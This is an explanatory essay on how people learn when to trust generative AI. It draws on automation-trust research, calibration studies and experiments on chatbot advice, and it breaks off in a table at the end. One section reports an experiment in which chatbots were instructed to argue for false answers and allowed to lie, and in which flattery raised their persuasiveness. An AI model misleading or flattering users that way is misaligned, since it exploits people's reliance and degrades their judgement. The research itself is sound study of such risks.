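# Learning Through Low-Stakes Trials When to Trust Generative AI

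## What it means to learn an AI tool's reliability by trying it

Generative AI tools, including well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, code, images or analysis in response to requests in ordinary language. Their output tends to read well whether or not it is correct, so users have to keep deciding what to accept, check or discard. People are often advised to learn this by trying the tool on everyday tasks where mistakes would do little harm and seeing how well it does.

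A trial is low-stakes when an error does little harm, can be reversed and, ideally, is easy to spot. Examples include asking for a summary of a report one has already read, or for a draft of an email one was going to rewrite anyway. The advice assumes that such trials give people a better idea of when the tool is right. That is plausible, but someone could run a hundred trials and miss most of the errors, or notice them and draw the wrong lesson.

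### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for this problem is older than generative AI and comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance on it, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. If designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, most of its warnings will be false, and operators will learn to ignore them.

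*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

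Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Lee and See define trust broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, trust means a user's belief about how likely a generative AI tool is to do a task correctly, a narrower sense that is easier to measure. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs or using the tool where it does not help. Under-use means rejecting or avoiding the tool where it would have helped.

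### Why calibration is not enough

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a user's trust in a tool and the tool's capability. If trust is expressed as a probability, a user is calibrated when the tool is right about as often as the user expects.

Suppose a tool is right on 80% of summaries and 40% of citations, and a user expects 60% on both. On an even mix of the two tasks, this user is perfectly calibrated, since the tool is right 60% of the time, but has no reason to use the tool for summaries and not for citations. The user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the tasks a tool does well from those it does badly, or its right outputs from its wrong ones. Lee and See divide this ability more finely. In their terms, the user's trust lacks "resolution", because it doesn't separate different levels of capability, and "functional specificity", because it attaches to the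 system as a whole rather than to particular functions.

The size of this loss depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose there are 100 summaries and 100 citations, each correct output counts as a gain of one, and each user relies on the tool without checking for any task where they expect a net gain.

| Cost of a wrong output | User who expects 60% on both | User who knows it is 80% and 40% |
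|---|---|---|
| One | Uses the tool for everything: 120 right, 80 wrong, net gain 40 | Uses it for summaries only: 80 right, 20 wrong, net gain 60 |
| Two | Uses it for nothing: net gain 0 | Uses it for summaries only: net gain 40 |

The same calibrated belief leads a user to rely on the tool too much for citations when errors do little harm, and too little for summaries when errors do more harm. If the work shifts to nine citations for every summary, the tool's overall success rate drops to 44%, and a user who still expects 60% is no longer calibrated even on average.

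Even a user who knows that 80 summaries in 100 are right has to learn to tell which 20 are wrong. Learning to judge individual outputs is probably harder than learning roughly which tasks to delegate.

### The jagged frontier and the advice to experiment

This matters mainly because AI tools are much better at some tasks than others, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes widely read guides to AI, recalls in *The Shape of AI*, on his newsletter One Useful Thing, that he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023, in work that included an experiment with management consultants. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do. It is jagged because AI fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at some that they find hard.

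Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make comparison with people part of their definition of jaggedness. A model whose strengths and weaknesses matched the human pattern would count as smooth, however uneven its raw scores. They measure each ability by how far the model is from the human average, in standard deviations of human scores. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the average of a skilled human group on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. A person that good at mathematics would rarely be that bad at the puzzles, so experience with people is a poor guide to the model's abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see what a model does best may overestimate how well it does at its worst.

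Average scores are not enough to tell users when to trust an AI tool. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans illustrates why with a bridge. Its pylons are the points where a model has solid knowledge, and the planks between them sag more the longer the gap. If the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, their average is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the gap they experience averages 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every gap once can therefore make a tool look safer than it is in use. Users also need to know the length of the particular gap they are crossing, and neither average gives them that.

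Mollick recommends experimenting with AI. "Just use it a lot for everything you possibly can," he told Stanford Seed, an institute at Stanford's business school, in 2024. He gave ten hours as a "loose rule of thumb" for how long it takes to get a feel for what the systems do well and badly. *Getting started with AI*, published on One Useful Thing in November 2024, repeats the figure and advises users to spend those hours on tasks that matter to them, starting in their own field of expertise, where wrong answers are easiest to spot.

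Mollick argues that users cannot simply read the instructions for an AI tool because nobody has written them. The companies that build the models have not tested them on the daily work of a small business in Sierra Leone, to take one of his examples. He argues that rules for wording requests do not fill the gap either, because researchers still disagree about the basics and small changes in formatting can alter the results. General warnings have a more basic problem, which is that they give users no grounds for treating one task differently from another. If the user in the example above reads that AI makes mistakes and lowers both estimates from 60% to 50%, the estimate for citations becomes more accurate but the one for summaries becomes less accurate.

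A more specific guide might do better. Morris and colleagues propose that developers publish profiles of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and build tutorials that demonstrate them. This seems worth doing, though it would not replace trials. One European catalogue of occupational skills has around 14,000 entries, and a profile that covered them all would be too long for most users to take in. The strengths and weaknesses a person encounters also depend on how well that person writes requests, so two users of the same model may need different profiles.

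Gans offers something close to a formal version of Mollick's advice. In his model a user tests the tool on one task after another, checks each result, and gradually builds a map of where it is reliable. The fastest method he considers is to test wherever one is least sure. After *t* checked trials, and once an initial phase of *t*₀ trials is over, the greatest uncertainty left anywhere on the map is at most

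4σ²γ/(*t* − *t*₀),

where σ² is the noise in the user's checking and γ is the most that *t* trials could reveal about the map. For a narrow workflow with stable templates γ grows slowly, and the uncertainty shrinks fast. For open-ended work that varies in many ways γ grows quickly, and learning can be very slow.

Testing a tool where one is least sure of it means deliberately using it where it may well fail, and Gans notes that people with much at stake cannot risk this. That is the best argument for keeping the trials low-stakes. There is also no single number of hours that is right for everybody. Ten hours might be plenty for someone who summarises the same kind of report every week and far too few for someone whose requests never repeat. Mollick presents the ten-hour figure as a rule of thumb and cites no measurements for it. It also dates from a time when most people met AI as a chatbot,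 whereas Mollick subtitled his February 2026 guide "It's not just chatbots anymore". An agent that works alone on a long task returns fewer results per hour, so an hour with it may teach less.

### Five conditions for learning from trials

A low-stakes trial improves later decisions only if the user can tell whether the output was right, adjusts their belief about the tool's reliability enough, recognizes which tasks the lesson applies to, and acts on it. The tool must also stay similar enough for the lesson to remain valid.

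To tell whether an output was right, a user needs ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the tool about its correctness. Citations are easy to check because the user can look them up. With a summary of an unread document, the user can only judge whether it sounds plausible. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that good intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on the chance to learn its regularities. They describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could eventually learn from the tests whether they had been right, but a person who skims AI summaries for a year may never get such feedback. Mollick's suggestion to start in one's own field helps because the user can check outputs against what they already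 know.

Feedback then has to change the belief by a sensible amount. Suppose the user who expects 60% holds that view about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials. Checking ten citations and finding four right should lower the estimate for citations to 50%. If the 60% has the weight of a hundred trials, the same evidence lowers it only to 58%. If it has the weight of a single trial, one failure halves it to 30%. Which of these users is being reasonable is not obvious in advance, because small samples can mislead. A tool that gets 40% of citations right will get six or more out of ten about one time in six. Some beliefs hardly change at all. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his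 confidence in the individual cases stayed as strong as before.

Whether a user applies a lesson to the right tasks depends on which tasks they consider similar. In Gans's model, each result changes the user's estimate of reliability for tasks they regard as close, but not for distant ones. A user who treats all tasks as similar may give up on summaries after a few false citations, while one who treats every request as unique learns almost nothing from any of them. The jagged frontier makes it hard to judge which tasks are similar. Starting in one's own field makes applying the lesson harder in one respect, since the user must then extend it to subjects where errors are difficult to see.

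Users who have learned how reliable a tool is may not act on that knowledge because, as Lee and See argued, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A user may know that citations need checking and still skip the check at the end of a long day. Users can also rely on a tool too little. Mollick discusses an experiment in which doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors without it, while the model working alone beat both groups. He explains this partly by the doctors overruling the model even when it was right, and partly by many of them typing in narrow questions as if it were a search engine. The narrow questions suggest that these doctors had not yet learned what the tool could do.

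The tool also has to stay the same long enough for what users learn about it to remain true. Mollick pointed out in an interview with Sana Labs that counting the letters in a word and solving mathematics olympiad problems were both known weaknesses of chatbots until models that reason step by step overcame them. In the comparison by Morris and colleagues, the score on the visual puzzles rose from 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75% with Gemini 3 Pro, against a human average of 64%. A user who had learned not to give such puzzles to the older model would have been wrong about the newer one. Gans calls a related problem the abstention trap. People who use a tool only where they already think it safe get no feedback from anywhere else, so they don't discover improvements in other areas until they try the tool there. In his model this happens even though he assumes that updates never make anything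 worse. If updates sometimes do, old lessons can lead users to trust the tool too much as well as too little.

### Cheap tasks and costly ones

The main objection to learning from low-stakes trials is that low-stakes tasks may not resemble high-stakes ones. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it. It calls a learning environment "kind" when the two match closely, which makes accurate inference possible, and "wicked" when they don't, in which case experience can mislead even an attentive learner. Someone who has spent ten hours using a chatbot for recipes and holiday plans has learned something about its reliability on those tasks, but perhaps very little about its reliability on contracts.

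Low-stakes trials can still use serious material. A lawyer can run last year's contract through the tool, when its problems are already known and nothing depends on the result. This removes most of the mismatch in subject matter between trials and real use, but a person testing a tool with some curiosity is still in a different position from the same person relying on it against a deadline.

Casual practice also reveals little about rare errors. A tool that fails once in a hundred attempts has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a user would need about 300 successes in a row. Nobody needs that much assurance to draft emails, but someone using the tool for drug doses or court filings might, and casual practice will not provide it. Low-stakes trials therefore seem best suited to finding large differences,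 such as the one between 80% on summaries and 40% on citations, and much less suited to certifying a tool for work where a single error has serious consequences.

The following sections present evidence from experiments, field trials and usage records on how well people find even the large differences. Each study tests one or more of the five conditions, starting with a laboratory task in which people received the correct answer after every decision.

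## An experiment in which people learned to read an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people sensibly adjust their beliefs about when an AI is right, given almost ideal conditions for learning. They recruited 200 adults online, who each made 50 judgements in a session that typically took nine minutes. The only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence, and participants learned the correct answer after every judgement.

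### The task and the four conditions

On each trial, participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct or wrong, were told at once whether they were right, and earned one cent for each right judgement. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could beat chance only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers had generated the confidence scores from probability distributions.

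Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. In the first three, the AI was more likely to be right when it was more confident, but the confidence level at which it became worth believing varied between conditions. In the fourth, higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
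|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The AI was right half the time in every condition, so a participant who always gave the same answer would score about 50%. A higher score is therefore evidence that the participant was using the AI's confidence. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, a participant could have scored 80% by always answering "correct", without learning anything.

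Someone who knew the distributions could have scored 97% with a simple cut-off. In the standard condition, the best rule was to believe the AI whenever its confidence was above 50%. The cut-off was about 75% in the overconfident condition and 25% in the underconfident one. In the reversed condition, the best rule was to believe the AI only when its confidence was below 50%.

### What participants learned

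Accuracy rose substantially in all four conditions. In the standard condition, it started at a surprisingly low 62%, given that participants could have done well from the first trial by believing the AI when its confidence was above 50% and doubting it when it was below. Part of what they learned must have been to use the AI's stated confidence at all. Some may have started by trying to count the dots.

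Li and Steyvers report two rates because accuracy alone does not distinguish people who learned which answers to believe from people who became more suspicious in general. The hit rate is the share of the AI's right answers that participants judged correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its wrong answers that they judged correct. Growing suspicion would lower both. In the standard condition, the hit rate rose from 72% to 90% while the false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%, so participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the overconfident condition, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of the right ones.

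In the reversed condition, the average hit rate rose from 51% to 73% and the average false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 35%. But Li and Steyvers classed 44% of participants in that condition as non-learners, because their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other conditions. The cut-off is rough, since someone who guessed throughout would have about a 13% chance of being classed as a learner. Even so, people coped much better with confidence that was too high or too low than with reversed confidence.

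Participants' calibration improved too. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|,

where group *i* contains nᵢ of the N answers, aᵢ is the share of them that are right and cᵢ is their average confidence. Zero means perfect calibration, which does not guarantee discrimination.

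Li and Steyvers adapted the formula to measure people by replacing cᵢ with the share of trials on which participants judged the AI correct. The resulting error fell in every condition. But the adapted measure reflects participants' choices as well as their beliefs. A participant who knows that the AI is right 70% of the time at some confidence level should answer "correct" every time, and the formula would count that as an error of 30 points. The problem is fairly small here because at most confidence levels the AI was right far more or far less than half the time. In the overconfident condition, it was right about 26% of the time at a stated 70% and about 95% of the time at a stated 80% (calculated from the distributions).

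### The learning model, one trial at a time

To describe how people got there, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two changing quantities, baseline trust *b* and sensitivity to confidence *w*. It works in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy the participant expects, the model assumes a straight line:

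log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*).

Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Raising *b* makes the person more trusting at every confidence level. If *w* is zero, the person ignores the AI's confidence, and if *w* is negative, the person trusts the AI less as its confidence rises. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. A person with those values expects the AI to be right about 65% of the time when its stated confidence is 50%.

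After each trial the model calculates a prediction error, δ = *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then changes both quantities using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning and makes learning proportional to surprise:

new *b* = *b* + α × δ

new *w* = *w* + α × δ × log-odds(*c*).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves a participant's belief. Suppose the average participant has an α of 0.18 for both quantities and sees a stated confidence of 80%, but the AI is wrong.

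1. The expected log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which is an expected accuracy of about 83%.
2. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.45, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.39 = 0.48.
4. The next time the stated confidence is 80%, the expected log-odds are 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.39 = 1.12, which is an expected accuracy of about 75%.

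If the AI had been right, the expectation would have risen only from 83% to 84%, because the participant already expected success. Because the confident mistake lowered *w*, the participant also gives less weight to low stated confidence, and now expects an answer with a stated confidence of 20% to be right 45% of the time, up from 41%.

The learning rate of 0.18 is illustrative. It is the centre of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting their model. The fitted model estimated separate rates for *b* and *w* and for right and wrong answers. In the overconfident condition, for instance, baseline trust changed faster after the AI's errors (0.46) than after its correct answers (0.29), while in the underconfident condition it changed faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the results that best reveal how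 the AI is miscalibrated.

By the last trial, *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one, as expected if people were correcting for the bias. The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements, compared with 50% expected by chance.

In the model, learners in the reversed condition finished with an average *w* of −2.15, while non-learners finished at 0.01. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but had not learned that it suggested the AI was wrong. After the AI's errors, learners adjusted their sensitivity at a rate of 0.50 and non-learners at 0.015. This difference describes the failure more than it explains it, since a low learning rate just means that someone adjusts little. But the two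 groups changed their baseline trust at similar rates, which suggests that non-learners were responding to the feedback. They seem to have revised their overall trust in the AI but missed the pattern in when it was right.

### A much clearer signal than real models give

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that 50 trials in one session cannot show whether the learning lasts or transfers, and that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or never. The feedback in their experiment was also always correct. A lack of feedback may also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this confidence drifted towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Telling people whether each decision was correct reduced the drift.

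A bigger difference from everyday use is that the confidence signal was much more informative. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The confidence distributions in the first three conditions give an AUROC of about 0.998. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews studies of language models answering factual questions and reports that most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

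If the dot task had used signals that weak, with distributions of the same shape, even someone who knew the distributions exactly could have scored only about 64% to 77%, below the 86% to 88% that participants reached. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with a weak signal (an AUROC of 0.71), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by rejecting low-confidence answers also meant rejecting 52% of the right answers. Even users who have learned all they can from such a model's confidence must therefore choose between over-reliance and under-use.

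A badly overconfident model can still give a modest signal of this kind. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach. It solved nine of the 87 that survived an audit. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, but its actual success rate was 10%. In the largest confidence group, which had 42 problems, it gave an average chance of 53% and solved 5%, a gap of 48 points. The average gap across all the groups, known as the expected calibration error (ECE), was 51 points.

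The AUROC was 0.71, however, and the 17 problems with the highest ratings included four of the nine successes. A mathematician who had learned to ignore the percentages could still have used the ranking to decide where to start. With only nine successes, the estimate of the ranking's value is imprecise.

### One task, one correction

Participants in the dot task had to learn one fixed relationship between confidence and accuracy, but in language models this relationship varies with the difficulty of the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was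 34% and the true chance of success was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%.

Within a single task, people might well learn to correct for this. In Li and Steyvers's model, a *b* of about −0.8 and a sensitivity, *w*, of about 2.3 would fix both errors, and participants reached higher sensitivities. Correcting across tasks is harder because models in the same study were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admissions test and mostly underconfident on science trivia. A correction learned on one would make users' judgement worse on the other.

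The gap between confidence and accuracy can vary widely by task, even for a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). When Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked it questions about financial documents, the gap was 16 points. For the Ultra version on open conjectures, it was 51 points. The comparison is rough because these researchers used different methods and Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers. But calibration also varied by task within one study. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 3 points for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice forecasts about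 scientific mechanisms, and at least 16 points for every model on whether an advance was feasible.

Sánchez also found that when GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents to search, all 123 of its answers came with a confidence between 90 and 100. A user could learn from feedback that answers marked "98% sure" are right less often than that, but would have little basis for telling a right answer from a wrong one. Grading errors do not affect the narrow range of confidence scores.

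What someone learns about one model's confidence may also not apply to another model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 models by the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score at 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst at 0.367. Someone who had learned to take the larger model's confidence seriously would be wrong to treat the smaller model's the same way.

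Even the reversed condition has some real counterparts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on matching three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. For five of the six, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. Lee chose the answers because their style was misleading about age, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it suggests that confidence may be least useful on questions where the obvious clue is wrong, and users may not know which questions those are.

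### Words instead of percentages

Chatbots do not usually display a confidence score, so users have to judge from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

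People thought answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" were less likely to be correct than those that began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence in the answers, but did not make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may word their answers differently, but readers' habit of treating length as a sign of accuracy is less likely to have changed.

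A lack of hedging can mislead as well. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o to express certainty or doubt in each answer, and 15% of its most confidently worded answers were wrong. They also note that models rarely do so unless prompted, and that people rely on plain answers even more than on confidently worded ones. Users may therefore read a plain answer as confident when the model hasn't indicated how certain it is.

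An AI's wording can indicate how likely its answer is to be right. In one test in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a system built on the Qwen language model was right 80% of the time when it used words such as "confident" or "certainly", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". With feedback, people could probably learn to interpret these differences much as Li and Steyvers's participants learned to interpret percentages. But 67% of the system's answers contained no such words, and 59% of those were right.

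## Conversations with a helpful or a misleading chatbot, with and without the answers

Participants in the dot task saw only an AI's choice and a confidence score, and learned the correct answer every time. Most chatbot users instead get a fluent explanation and can ask questions about it, but may never find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can work out how reliable a chatbot is by talking to it, with and without learning the answers afterwards.

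### Five conversations with an advisor

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on their own and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls.) Jones and colleagues wanted hard questions, and students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

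Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told the advisor which answer to argue for, and allowed the models to lie. The advisor argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Reliance in the table is the share of participants who then switched to the advisor's answer.

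| Experiment | People advised | Correct answers shown afterwards? | Followed an advisor that had always been right | Half the time right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
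| 4, human advisors | 123 adults recruited online | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2 were identical except for the feedback, but they took place at different times, so the students might have differed too. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Another 217 students in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

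### What the answers taught people

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Participants in Experiment 2 followed the two models at almost identical rates, and the gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. With feedback, participants in Experiment 3 followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time.

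But everyone who followed the model on that last question gave up a correct answer. Feedback cut the share of participants misled by the unhelpful model from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the helpful model from 38% to 67%. Averaged over the two models, about 44% of participants gave up a correct answer with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback had taught participants how reliable the model had been so far, but not how to recognise a false argument. Relying on a chatbot's record is sensible, since one with a good record does not usually start giving false answers on the fifth question.

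Experiment 1 supports the same conclusion. On the last question, the model argued for the correct answer with about half the participants and for the wrong answer with the rest. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conversations raised participants' average confidence in their answers to that question from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

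Even with feedback, learning was incomplete. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed a model they had just seen fail four times, although they could have kept their own answer. They had noticed the failures, and rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance. Here it was widest on a question where participants had little confidence in their own answer.

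### Trust that starts high

Participants relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and less once feedback exposed its errors. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to the model once it had proved reliable. Among conversations in Experiment 1 in which the model and the participant disagreed, participants sided with the model that was right half the time in 77% of cases in the first round and 54% in the fourth. For the model that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 2, where participants never learned the answers, reliance showed no consistent change over the first four conversations.

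Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models is "lost rather than gained". That fits best where people were unsure to begin with. A helpful model persuaded 95% of participants in Experiment 1 and 90% in Experiment 2, so confirmation that it had been right added little. In Experiment 3, where participants had to abandon an answer they felt sure of, the model persuaded 67% with confirmation and 38% without. With about 50 people in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so good results do seem to increase reliance when it isn't already high.

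The one-line hints in Experiment 3 stated which answer was correct. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation was more persuasive overall (42% against 17% for hints), but the effect of the track record on how often people switched was not reliably larger in conversation. People may have been learning simply whether the source's answers tend to be right, and an exchange of messages gave them little extra help with that.

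Participants in Experiment 4 ended up with GPT-5's answer in 83% of conversations and the human advisor's in 65%. Compared with a mixed record, a perfect one raised reliance on GPT-5 from 55% to 90% but made no clear difference for human advisors. One likely reason is that the human advisors were ordinary participants who often could not explain why their assigned answer was correct. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The experiment therefore compares a chatbot with a random stranger, and an expert might well have benefited more from a good record.

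Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When a model's first message flattered the participant, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. It also can't account for most of the persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive despite using flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

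Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than anyone else.

### Why conversation did not replace feedback

A user who never learns the correct answer can still compare the advice with their own opinion. Whether that helps depends on how often the user is right. On questions with two options, if the user is right with probability *p* and the advisor, independently, with probability *a*, the chance that they agree is

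*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect advisor on 90% of questions but with an always-wrong advisor on only 10%, so the user can soon tell them apart. A user who is right half the time can expect to agree with any advisor on 50% of questions, however accurate the advisor is. Jones and colleagues built this situation into the first four conversations. Each participant had been right about two of the questions and wrong about two, and in every condition the advisor agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge the advisor's accuracy by counting agreements.

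This may explain why earlier studies had more encouraging results. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), whose participants learned to tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback, apparently by trusting advisors more when they confidently agreed with them. This strategy works only for people whose own answers tend to be right.

Participants still had the quality of the arguments to go on, and they did pick up on it. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, when the model disagreed with participants during the first four rounds, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had rejected its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth round. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

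People's ability to resist false arguments also depended heavily on their confidence. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the models an advantage of about 17 percentage points against someone who was 90% confident, and about one point against someone who was 50% confident. People often ask chatbots questions they are unsure about, which is when they are least able to resist false arguments.

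One question, unlike most of the others, let people quickly check the chatbot's claim for themselves. It asked when a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 sounds right. A jar that was half full on day 5 would be full on day 6. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. Across all questions, the models conceded in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer.

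These results count less against Mollick's advice to start in one's own field than they may seem to. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to what they knew, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A pharmacist who tests a chatbot on common drug interactions is much more like the user who is right 90% of the time, and could probably learn a good deal without anyone marking the answers.

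### Tasks that check themselves

Some everyday tasks provide the feedback that Jones and colleagues had to supply, while others provide little or none.

| Task | What the user usually finds out | What may stay hidden |
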